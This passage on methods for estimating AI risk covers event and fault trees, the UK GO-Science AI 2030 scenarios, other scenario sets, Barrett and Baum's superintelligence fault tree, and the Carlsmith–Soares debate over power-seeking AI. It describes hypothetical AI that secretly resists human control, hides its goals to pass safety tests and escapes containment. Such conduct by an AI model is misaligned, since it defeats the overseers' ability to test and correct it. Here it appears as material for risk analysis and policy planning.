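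$$P(A, M, S \mid E) = P(A \mid E)\,P(M \mid E, A)\,P(S \mid E, A, M) = 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.15$$

To keep the example short, assume that income support holds on every other path after the launch. The 0.15 is then the whole probability of failure given the event. If the event itself has a probability of 0.3, the chance that the AI goes on sale and income support then fails is

$$P(E, A, M, S) = 0.3 \times 0.15 = 0.045$$

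Suppose the report on the exercise opens with the sentence "There is a 15 percent chance that AI will overwhelm income support." The sentence leaves out the condition, so the correct figure is 4.5 percent. A finance minister relying on the 15 percent figure, who can afford to prepare for only one disaster, might put this one ahead of a flood that has a 10 percent chance and would do the same damage.

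The smaller number can mislead too. After the launch, the chance of failure is 15 percent, so an official who remembers only the 4.5 percent will underestimate the risk. A good report would give both figures and state, in the same sentence as the 15 percent, that it assumes the launch happens. The 4.5 percent also leaves out failures with other causes, such as a recession.

People can also lose track of the condition while estimating. The Bureau of Reclamation's manual describes this as a challenge with detailed trees, because estimators have to take the earlier events as given even when they are very unlikely. Suppose an economist doubts the office AI will ever work and so lowers the three probabilities to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. Their product is 0.048 instead of 0.15, and multiplying by 0.3 for the launch gives about 1.4 percent. This is less than a third of the right figure, because the economist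 has counted the doubt about the launch four times.

The number of branches can also distort the answer. An analyst might replace the single step from fast adoption to mass layoffs with four steps, in which managers propose cuts, boards approve them, unions fail to stop them and courts allow them. If each step gets a reasonable-sounding probability of 0.8, the combined probability is 0.41 instead of 0.6, and the chance that income support fails drops from 15 percent to about 10, even though nobody has learned anything new about layoffs. The manual warns analysts against lowering a risk estimate just by adding branches.

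A tree with ten yes-or-no questions has up to 1,024 paths, so analysts have to prune it. The manual allows them to drop unlikely paths but warns that they may underestimate the risk if they drop too many, or if a dropped path would matter under different conditions.

### Three failures with a shared cause

Suppose three teams each trace the effects of the office AI through one context. The jobs team studies whether income support fails, the public finance team studies whether the government can still borrow at an affordable rate, and the banking team studies whether a large bank collapses. Each team reports a 0.15 chance of severe failure given the event. A minister reads all three reports and wants to know how likely it is that all three failures happen at once.

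The reports don't contain the answer. If the three failures are independent, the chance of all three is 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.003. If they always happen together, it is 0.15, which is about 44 times as high.

The three failures are unlikely to be independent because the same layoffs would strain all three contexts. Suppose that severe failures happen only after fast adoption and mass layoffs, which together have a probability of 0.3 given the event. If both occur, each context has a 0.5 chance of failing, regardless of the other two. Each team would still report 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, but the chance of all three failures would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.038.

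The table compares the three cases. The last row uses hypothetical costs of $10 billion for one failure, $20 billion for two, and $100 billion for all three. The third figure is so much higher because nobody is left who can pay for a rescue.

| Given the event | Independent failures | Shared cause | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one context fails | 0.386 | 0.263 | 0.15 |
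| Chance that all three fail | 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Average number of failures | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average cost | $4.7 billion | $7.1 billion | $15 billion |

All three columns are consistent with the same three reports. If the costs simply added up, the average would be $4.5 billion in every column, and the minister could safely read the reports one at a time. But if failures make each other worse, their combined cost is more than the sum of their separate costs.

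*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth. It also argues that these harms will interact, making their combined effect much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Bales defends each of these claims only as plausible enough to deserve more study.

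His main argument is that some harms reduce a society's capacity to deal with others, and he describes four ways this could happen. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest that weakens the state. Handling one harm uses up people and money, as when Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities may not notice the damage, or may have little reason to repair it. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong.

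This helps explain why tracing each context separately hides the problem. The banking team will probably assume that the government can rescue a large bank, because it can today. The public finance team will assume that banks will keep buying government bonds. Each team treats the other contexts as fixed, and its assumption is reasonable until the failure that the other team is studying occurs.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Event Tree Analysis*, a related weakness of event trees is that analysts assume events are independent and so can miss failures with a common cause. But analysts don't have to assume this, because the probabilities on a tree can depend on everything earlier along the path. The three teams could share one tree, with adoption and layoffs near the start and the three contexts after them. The banking team would then have to give separate probabilities for a bank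 collapse when the government can still borrow and when it can't.

Bales gives no probabilities and deliberately focuses on interactions that make things worse. He notes that some would help, for example if a dramatic AI accident led to careful regulation that prevented other harms. The office AI would also cut costs for the firms that use it, and their higher profits might support the banks and tax revenue while the layoffs hurt both. So his paper is a good reason to look for links between contexts, but it doesn't show that the right answer for the three failures is close to 0.15.

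### Reactions by people and governments

The chain from adoption to failed income support includes no action by anyone to stop it. A futures wheel can have the same gap if participants list only the event's effects on people and not people's responses.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that two accounts of slow-moving AI danger include feedback that makes the harm grow but leave out feedback that would slow it, and that both treat people as onlookers. The accounts are the gradual disempowerment argument of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh's scenario in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. As counterexamples, Jedlička cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm riots of the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He adds that workers who lose their jobs to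 AI are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier generations were.

These cases show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance changes the outcome. Jedlička says that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. He also acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues expect little effective opposition because they assume that a security apparatus strengthened by AI could hold off a revolution.

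Bales thinks the harms wear down a society's ability to respond, while Jedlička expects them to provoke a response. They could both be right at different times. A government that still has money and public trust can react strongly to the first wave of layoffs but may be unable to respond after the third.

In an event tree, a reaction is just another fork. Suppose that after mass layoffs there is a 0.4 chance that parliament passes emergency funding in time, and that this cuts the chance of income support failing from 0.5 to 0.2. The probability of failure given the event is then

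$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times (0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.5) = 0.114$$

Leaving out the reaction made the risk look about a third higher than it was. But reactions can also do harm. An emergency tax on AI companies might save the benefit offices but bankrupt a bank that had lent heavily to those companies. A hasty ban might push the work abroad, so the jobs would still be lost, along with the tax revenue. Participants therefore need to trace a reaction through all the contexts, just as they would the event.

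### Effects before the event

People sometimes react to an event before it happens. Jedlička uses the example of a bank run. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if its finances were sound. Expectations about AI could work in a similar way. Years before anyone sells a cheap office AI, firms might stop hiring trainees, students might avoid accounting, and lenders might turn down office workers who want a 30-year mortgage.

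Jedlička calls an extreme case of this a *social singularity*. Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a threshold, such as the arrival of AGI or of AI that rapidly improves itself, after which change would be profound. A social singularity is a break in society caused by people expecting that threshold, and it can happen before the threshold is reached. Jedlička reserves the term for responses strong enough to redirect the development, use or regulation of AI, so an ordinary protest doesn't count. The AI executives who were already planning for a public revolt in 2026, before any catastrophe, are a milder example of acting on an expectation.

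Firms, workers and governments that anticipate the launch have time to prepare or panic, which is another reason the background on launch day will differ from today's. Anticipation may also change the probability of the launch, because a strong enough campaign against the office AI could prevent it. Jedlička points out that a prediction of technological singularity could defeat itself in this way.

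Expectations can also do damage when the event never happens. In the example of the three teams, the chance of a launch followed by a bank collapse is 0.3 × 0.15, or 0.045. Suppose there is also a 0.07 chance that nobody launches the office AI but fear of it causes a run on a bank that lends mainly to office workers, and the bank collapses. The total chance of a bank collapse from these two causes is 0.115, and a trace that starts on launch day covers less than half of it.

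Jedlička doesn't offer a procedure for adding such effects to a scenario, and he thinks major social disruptions are very hard to predict. The third version of Glenn's wheel may help a little. One team lists the trends and events that led up to the change, a second lists its present effects, and a third its future ones. For the office AI, the organisers could ask the second team what people are already doing because they expect the launch. Glenn admits that the finished diagram is hard to draw on flat paper.

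## Describing complete future worlds

People who make end-state scenarios need a way to narrow a huge number of possible worlds to a few that busy officials will read, though they don't have to choose an event. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has done this for AI twice and explained its procedure both times. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) contains five worlds, developed quickly in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that November. *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced them in June 2026.

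### From 32 worlds to five

The 2023 team drew on more than 70 experts and began with 27 uncertainties, such as market structure, self-improving AI and public sentiment. It grouped them into five *critical uncertainties*, factors that are important and hard to predict: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each one, it wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The capability outcomes, for example, ranged from "call and response" systems that work under human oversight and do not improve themselves to an early AGI that can set its own goals. GO-Science called these pairs an "unrealistically binary simplification" but needed them to keep the number of combinations manageable.

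Five uncertainties with two outcomes each allow 32 possible worlds. The team compared every outcome with every other and threw out worlds whose parts didn't fit together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and interesting. The team put the detail back and wrote the stories only after this vote.

### How the consistency check works

The comparison of outcomes comes from *general morphological analysis*, a method for combining several factors that are hard to quantify. Analysts list the possible states of each factor and check whether each pair of states could hold in the same world. They then delete every world that contains an incompatible pair.

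The small version below uses three of the 2026 uncertainties, with two levels of each. The reasoning follows GO-Science's notes on how the uncertainties affect one another, but the verdicts are only illustrative.

| | Low adoption | High adoption | Few jobs displaced | Many jobs displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | Fits | Fits | Fits | Doubtful |
| High capability | Doubtful | Fits | Fits | Fits |
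| Low adoption | – | – | Fits | Clashes |
| High adoption | – | – | Fits | Fits |

The three factors give eight possible worlds. AI can hardly displace many workers if few employers use it, which rules out two worlds, one with low capability and one with high, and leaves six.

The doubtful pairs are harder to judge. Weak systems might still replace many workers if employers accepted poor results, and strong systems might go unused because of legal risk or distrust. The analysts' judgement on these two pairs determines how many of the eight worlds remain: six if they keep both pairs, five if they delete one, and four if they delete both.

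In the 2023 exercise there were 40 pairs to compare, and each pair occurred in eight of the 32 worlds. One wrong verdict could therefore hide a quarter of all the worlds, which makes it important to know what a team counts as a clash. CFG, which used the same method on its nine yes-or-no questions, published its exclusions. One of them is close to a contradiction. A single developer can hardly be a year ahead of all its rivals while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, at least if no treaty coordinates their work. (This exclusion involves three factors, so a check of pairs alone would have missed it.)

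CFG also excluded combinations that pair an arms race between the United States and China with AI that can't greatly speed up AI research. This pair occurs in 128 of CFG's 512 combinations. The team thought that governments would not make AI a security priority without such a speedup. A reasonable person could disagree with that forecast, because countries have raced to build weapons that don't speed up research, as Britain and Germany did with battleships.

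### Five worlds out of 15,625

In 2026 GO-Science added job displacement as a sixth uncertainty, renamed safety "security", and scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. This allows 15,625 (5^6) combinations. GO-Science describes five of them, four of which are based on worlds in the 2023 set.

| | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
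| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but capable models that anyone can download spread widely, including to criminals. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most remote work, but people stay in charge of it and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, AI replaces large numbers of office workers. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and the leading system secretly resists human control.

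The five worlds are well spread out. No two share more than one score, so together they include 75 of the 375 possible pairs of scores, the most that five worlds can include. But some important pairs are missing. The only world with a capability score of 5 has a security score of 1, so a planner can't use the set to study AI that outperforms experts and stays under control. Even if each world represents every combination within one point of it on every scale, the five cover only 1,220 combinations, or about 8 percent of the total. Many of the others would fail a consistency check, but probably not all.

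One world is enough to show that a plan can fail. Suppose a ministry wants to build its services on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In Take-Off, the notable developers have stopped releasing such models, and the ones already available fall further behind. Knowing that the plan fails there is useful to the ministry, however likely Take-Off is. Knowing that the plan worked in all five worlds would be much less useful, since it might still fail in the thousands of worlds that nobody described.

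The office chose the five worlds for variety, not at random, so counting them doesn't show how likely an outcome is. Unemployment reaches at least recession levels in two of the five, but that doesn't mean the chance of it is 40 percent.

GO-Science comes close to this mistake in its key findings. It lists themes that recur across most or all of the worlds and says that they reflect "underlying structural features". One theme is that AI capabilities will keep increasing, which recurs only because the team defined even the lowest capability score that way. Another is that a few companies will probably go on dominating the most advanced AI, although in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete. The office may be right on both points, and it collected separate evidence for them, but the five worlds add nothing to that evidence. In the same list, the office also describes some developments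 as "expected" or "likely", although it had declared judgements of likelihood outside its scope.

### The method's limits and the team's choices

GO-Science acknowledges the limits of its worlds. It gives them no likelihoods and leaves out any response by the UK government. The team generally assumed that people will use AI more if it is more capable. The stories include effects on society, such as loneliness or inequality, but the team did not give these effects a scale of their own.

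Some of these limits come from the method itself. A consistency check only sorts worlds into possible and impossible ones, so a team would have to estimate their likelihoods separately. Each added factor also multiplies the number of combinations, so any set short enough to read leaves out nearly all of them.

The other limits come from choices that another team could have made differently. The office left out British policy so that officials could try their own policies in each world. In the 2023 edition, GO-Science called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030, so every world is deliberately unrealistic in at least that respect. The 2023 team also left out worlds in which things go mostly well, because most of its experts thought good outcomes would require new policies. The 2026 team added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture.

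The team also chose what to assume about adoption, and as a result every world that scores 3 or more for capability scores 4 or 5 for adoption. GO-Science concedes that very capable AI could go largely unused, for example if access were restricted or if laws and habits got in the way, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. The method would have allowed the team to describe such a world.

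### What the revision changed

Because GO-Science published two editions, outsiders can check how much of the result depends on the team. The 2023 edition included "Unpredictable Advanced AI", a world with highly capable open models and a safety score of 1, and "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", which had a safety score of 4. In the 2026 edition, GO-Science merged them into Take-Off, which scores 1, saying that the two overlapped and that the new score fitted the world's themes more accurately. It did not claim that safe and very capable AI had become less plausible, so a reader who sees only the drop from 4 to 1 could mistake an editing decision for bad news about AI. The merger also means that planners can no longer compare a dangerous world with a fairly safe one in which AI is also very capable.

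Other changes do reflect what happened in between. The office renamed "AI Disappoints" to Slow Burn because it now thought AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively. It renamed "AI Wild West" to Open Frontier and lowered its capability score from 3 to 1 so that the scenario would represent a slowdown. The scores are slightly inconsistent. Slow Burn's access score is 2 in the office's list of changes but 3 in the story.

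The lowest level of the capability scale has become outdated fastest. The 2023 team's lowest plausible level for 2030 was a system limited to call and response. By June 2026, GO-Science was already describing agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help, so it raised the lowest level to systems that support scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs".

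In mathematics and computer science, AI passed this new level within six months. Anthropic (2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its models had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had assumed in many results about which problems are hard for computers. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was proved using AI.

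In the office's defence, computers can check answers in these fields, and it expected AI to outperform experts in some such fields even at the lowest level. It named software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation at that level, but listed mathematics only from the middle level up. AI may also still be unable in 2030 to drive breakthroughs in medicine, or to learn continuously once people are using it. But the lowest level is out of date as a general description of the weakest AI that 2030 could bring.

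This affects Slow Burn and Open Frontier, two of the five worlds. Their other features, such as slow adoption by companies and few job losses, could still come true, but they would now have to occur alongside stronger AI. The team's assumption left out this combination of high capability and low adoption.

### Four other sets of worlds

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, July 2025) describes eight future worlds, one for each combination of two variables. The first is whether AGI development is centralised in one actor or decentralised across several. The second is whether the outcome strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or halts AGI development. In "The New '90s", for example, centralised development strengthens the United States, and in "Cold War 2" decentralised development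 strengthens its adversaries. The team used 26 interviews to help test and revise the worlds.

Pavel and colleagues' set of worlds looks thorough because it fills every cell of a grid, which was possible partly because they used the outcome as one of the axes. They write that the worlds should demonstrate that centralisation is "a crucial determinant" of what happens to world power. The grid can't demonstrate this, because each outcome occurs once with centralised development and once without, so any support has to come from the arguments in the stories. They acknowledge that the set isn't comprehensive, that they looked for the futures with the largest impact rather than the most probable ones, and that any blind spots of the experts they interviewed may have carried over.

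*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four scenarios that differ only in the pace of AI progress: it stalls, slows down, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues scored AI in each scenario from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity and robotics. They also added eight variants with uneven abilities, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital Only AI". The scenarios are not complete worlds, because they describe AI but not the parliaments, companies and armies that use it, though other teams can build on them. Using evidence up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues could not rule out any of the four, even a stall at roughly the level AI had reached by then. Results from autumn 2026 have since ruled out that stall.

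CFG's *The future of AI* sorts its five scenarios by the speed of progress and by whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario is a dated story with two endings. In "Plateau", developers run short of good data, and in 2027 the leading company bets on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, the run produces disappointing results, AI shares crash, and most people get time to adapt. In the other, the run succeeds, and four months later a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. A research collective breaks its safeguards by December, and ransomware attacks overwhelm shops and local governments.

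A planner reading "Plateau" can see which event separates the two endings and how little time there is to react. Because the story is dated, planners can also reject it early. In "Plateau", progress levels off by late 2026 for lack of data and money. That did not happen, so planners can already set that timeline aside or move the plateau to a later year. Someone who has only a description of 2030 may have to wait much longer to find out whether it is wrong.

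The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held a workshop in March 2025 for about 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota selected five worlds from the 30 combinations of five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. They favoured extreme cases because these are usually neglected. They left out worlds where progress stops at AGI because they expected AGI to lead almost at once to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities.

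| | What varies | Worlds | How the worlds come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2026 | Six uncertainties | 5 | A few dated turning points |
| Pavel and colleagues | Centralisation of AGI development, effect on world power | 8 | Assumptions and signposts |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Pace of AI progress | 4, plus 8 variants | Trends in AI ability |
| CFG | Speed of progress, centralisation | 5, with 2 endings each | Dated stories |
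| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Capability, control, number of leading developers | 5 | Trends in AI ability |

### How readers go wrong

A consistency check shows that a future world makes sense but not how likely it is, and the two are easy to confuse. In Take-Off, an arms race leads people to dismiss safety concerns. They therefore give the leading system control of critical systems, which makes its hidden goals dangerous. Each step helps explain the next, but the story doesn't show how often an arms race would lead to these later steps.

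A set of scenarios can include worlds that its writers consider highly unlikely. Two of the five worlds in the Canadian set contain superintelligence that people control, and only one contains superintelligence that they don't. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider human control of superintelligence highly unlikely, but they included it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. A reader who judged likelihood by counting worlds would wrongly conclude that they think superintelligence is more likely to be controlled than not.

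Readers can also dismiss a world too quickly. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Officials could reject Take-Off because it seems like science fiction, while accepting Slow Burn too readily because it resembles the past.

Readers can just as easily forget that other worlds are possible, especially when one office passes a set to another. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 worlds for its own planning. It assumed high AI capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That looks like a good decision given AI's progress since then, but a hospital manager who receives the three worlds without the explanation would not know that anybody had considered slower progress, or that the three came from a much larger space of possible worlds.

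A description of 2030 can also obscure the worst years before it. In Slow Burn, AI shares fall sharply in 2028, credit and business investment shrink, and many start-ups collapse. By 2030 the market has mostly recovered. GO-Science mentions the crash in a few sentences, but a treasury that prepared for 2030 as described would be preparing for the recovery, although it would need the money two years earlier.

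The office also says that the real future could move from one world into another, and that slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a later breakthrough. It doesn't work out the steps of such a move or how long a government would have to change course. It does advise users to try out sudden shocks in each world, which would fill part of the gap. CFG's stories with dated events show that scenario writers can describe transitions if they write longer texts.

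### Worlds as tests of policy

People who describe such worlds can reply that much of this criticism applies the wrong standard. They want to test policies, and a test doesn't have to resemble the most likely conditions. Engineers crash-test cars, for example, even though most car journeys don't involve a crash.

GO-Science calls its version *stress testing*. Officials place a policy in each of the five worlds, ask what would help or hinder it and who would gain or lose, and then decide what to change now. For example, a law might require developers to pass a safety test before they release a model. In Slow Burn, the law would probably work well enough. In Open Frontier, users could strip out a model's safeguards after the test, and much of the world would rely on Chinese systems that Western rules have little power over. In Take-Off, the leading system is good at hiding its goals, so it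 might well pass the test. Without needing to know how likely any of the worlds is, officials who work through this might extend the law to modified models and pay for research into tests that a deceptive system can't fool.

This is a good reply as long as the improvements are cheap, but it is less convincing when policies compete for the same money. Suppose that protection against a world like Take-Off costs £1 billion and would prevent £50 billion of damage if that world came about. The protection is worth buying if the chance of such a world is above 2 percent. Officials can improve their estimate of the damage by studying the world, but they can't learn from it whether the chance is 10 percent or 0.1 percent.

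Cass-Beggs and da Mota make a similar calculation without monetary figures. They argue that even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were only 5 percent, governments would be irresponsible not to prepare, because the consequences could be so large. The argument is sound if the chance is 5 percent, but a government needs a forecast from another source to know whether the chance is anywhere near that.

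## Working backwards from a catastrophe or a goal

Analysts can estimate the chance of a disaster by starting from the disaster, listing the ways it could come about, and estimating how likely each one is. Safety engineers do this with fault trees. Analysts have also drawn fault trees for terrorist attacks and accidental nuclear war, and a few have tried them for AI.

### Building a fault tree

The analysts begin by defining the outcome, which engineers call the *top event*. "AI ruins the economy" is too vague, because nobody could say whether a given cause would be enough to produce it. In the office example, the top event could be that by the end of 2035 millions of people have lost their income and gone months without support.

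Next they list the routes to that outcome. Each route must be sufficient on its own, so an *OR gate* joins them. In the office example, the AI system could suddenly go on sale. Office work could also shrink a little every year with no single event causing the decline, much as in gradual disempowerment. Or a financial crisis could lead to layoffs, and firms could then buy software instead of rehiring.

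The analysts then split each route into conditions that must all hold, joined by an *AND gate*. They keep splitting until they reach conditions they can estimate or somebody can act on. These numbers are invented, and each one assumes that the earlier conditions in its row hold.

| Route | Conditions that must all hold | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden AI event | Launch (0.3), mass layoffs (0.3), income support fails (0.5) | 0.045 |
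| Slow erosion | Office work shrinks every year (0.3), too few new jobs appear (0.4), income support fails (0.5) | 0.06 |
| Financial crisis | Severe crisis (0.15), firms replace staff with AI (0.4), income support fails (0.5) | 0.03 |

The 0.045 is the result of the forward chain from launch to failed income support. To combine the three routes, the analysts work out the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from one. If the routes are independent, the probability of the top event T is

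$$P(T) = 1 - (1 - 0.045)(1 - 0.06)(1 - 0.03) \approx 0.129$$

The forward trace's estimate of 4.5 percent therefore covers only about a third of the risk of mass destitution, and a minister who took it for the total would greatly underestimate that risk.

The routes are not fully independent, because the same benefit offices appear in all three, but this affects the total less than one might expect. The total would be 0.135 if the routes never occurred together and 0.06 if they overlapped as much as possible. If the benefit system is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and its condition is the same for all three routes, the total is about 0.124.

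The tree also shows where to spend money. Preventing the launch altogether would reduce the total from 12.9 to 8.8 percent, but halving the chance that income support fails would reduce it to 6.6 percent, because that condition is part of every route. Participants in a forward trace might recommend better benefit offices too, but they couldn't know that this would also protect against a banking crisis.

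### A tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a disaster in which an AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, gains enough power to dominate the world, and uses that power to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions all have to hold:

- Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence at all.
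- People build a first AI that is capable of it, called a *seed AI*.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on them.

Preventing any one of the six would prevent the catastrophe. Further down, the tree has OR gates for the different ways each condition could come about. For instance, the seed AI could have human-level general intelligence, or it could be worse than people at most things but very good at AI research. It could also be a copy of a whole human brain, which would require scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form, and simulating it.

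Barrett and Baum also added possible safety measures, each with an arrow to every cause it could affect. They drew separate arrows because a measure may work much better on some causes than on others. For example, a board that reviews risky research might stop a large project that aims to imitate the brain but miss an AI that emerges from networks already in use.

They gave no probabilities, because they thought rigorous estimates would need much more research. In places they were also unsure of the logic, and marked the gate "AND/OR?". One such gate joins four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before the AI starts improving itself, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to later correction. If any one measure is enough to keep the AI safe, safety fails only when all four fail, but if the AI needs all four, safety fails when any one does.

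The choice of gate can matter far more than the probabilities, so analysts could learn more by finding out which gate is right than by spending years refining their estimates. If each of four measures has an independent 30 percent chance of failing, the chance that safety fails is 0.8 percent if all four must fail and 76 percent if one failure is enough. Even careful people mix the gates up. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the finished superintelligence escapes control, but in the next sentence they require both, as their definition of containment implies.

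The estimated risk also depends on how the top event is defined. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its future to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. If it is, the last three conditions no longer belong in the tree, and removing them can raise the estimated risk but not lower it.

### Causes and harms that nobody lists

A fault tree contains only causes of the chosen outcome. Barrett and Baum's tree has no branch for criminals who use AI to design a virus, because that is a different catastrophe. They acknowledge that other AI scenarios could do great harm. In the office example, two companies that own nearly all the AI systems might pay everyone a generous dividend in return for control over legislation. Nobody would lack an income, so this scenario would never appear in the tree, however many routes the analysts added. Somebody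 would have to identify the loss of self-government as a harm and draw another tree for it.

When reasoning backward, people also tend to propose routes they can tell as a short chain of causes, but real failures can be messier. For example, office employment might be down by 4 percent, rents up by a fifth, and a regional bank closed, all in the month when a software upgrade fails at the benefits agency. An AND gate could easily represent this combination, but somebody has to think of it first. One common aid is the premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why.

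Barrett and Baum allow for missing causes by adding a branch labelled "other" at many of the OR gates. This is better than treating the list as complete. Adding such a branch to the office tree, with a probability of 0.02, raises the total from 12.9 to 14.7 percent. But the 0.02 is a guess about causes nobody has identified, so officials can't use it to decide what to repair.

### When many cautious steps make a risk look small

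The best-known numerical estimate of this kind for AI follows one path in six steps. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, published it in 2021. It covers the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the result was far too low and gave his own quick numbers for the same steps.

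| By 2070, assuming the earlier steps | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that is capable and strategic enough, at a feasible cost | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
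| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers, because people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities. If they say "about 50 percent" at every step, a six-step argument gives 1.6 percent and a three-step argument gives 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. Critics call this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In the standard example, the forecaster Nate Silver in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and given him an even chance at each.

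The multiplication is correct. The error comes from giving later steps probabilities that don't take the earlier ones into account. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chances at the fourth should go up.

A small example shows how large the error can be. Imagine that governments will turn out to be either competent or incompetent at handling AI, with even odds. A disaster requires three things to go wrong. Each has a 10 percent chance if governments are competent and a 90 percent chance if they aren't. Taken separately, each has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5 percent. But once one thing has gone wrong, governments are probably incompetent, so the chance of the next rises to 82 percent, and the chance of the last to 89 percent. The correct answer is

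$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 0.5 \times 0.82 \times 0.89 \approx 0.365$$

This is almost three times as high as the careless answer.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many things to be true. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. He thought at least three parts of the AI argument could fail separately: that the technology will arrive, that it will be hard to make safe, and that people will fail to cope. How hard it is to make AI safe, for instance, has little to do with how well governments respond. He also put little weight on catastrophes that bypass his six steps, but he agreed that factors which make several steps more likely at once deserved more attention.

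Soares suggested breaking down the good outcome too, which is a useful check. In his example, which doesn't reflect his own view, survival needs three things with chances of 50, 75 and 60 percent. Its probability is then only 22.5 percent, and catastrophe looks likely. Carlsmith replied that humanity might still survive if one of the three was missing, so nobody should be certain that it needs them all. The same doubt applies to any list of supposedly necessary steps, including steps to disaster. If an analyst breaks down both outcomes and the two probabilities don't add up to 100 percent, something is wrong, but the analyst can't tell from this which breakdown to fix.

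The objection gives a reason to distrust the 5 percent, but it doesn't support 69 percent. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about how hard it is to build safe systems and how likely damage is to grow into a complete loss of power. With Soares's numbers for those two steps and Carlsmith's for the rest, the result is 27 percent. AI progress since 2021 has also made Carlsmith's first number look far too low. If we treat the first two of his six steps as certain, the other four give about 10 percent, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

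### Threatcasting

Some groups reason backward without numbers, as in *threatcasting*, which starts from a piece of fiction. *Thinking Like a Futurist* (Brown, 2021) describes it as a way to examine the worst future changes through a plausible story about a person who experiences a threat in a detailed setting.

Arizona State University and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point run a joint Threatcasting Lab. In May 2017 it brought 47 people together for two days to imagine how AI could serve as a weapon in 2027, intentionally or not. *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. Participants drew on specialists' talks about intelligence gathering, economics and the control of AI. They then invented "a person in a place doing a thing" and described the threat to that person. They worked backwards from this scenario to what people would have to do immediately,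 and within three years, to disrupt the threat, lessen it or recover from it. They also looked for *flags*, events that would warn people that the world was moving towards the scenario.

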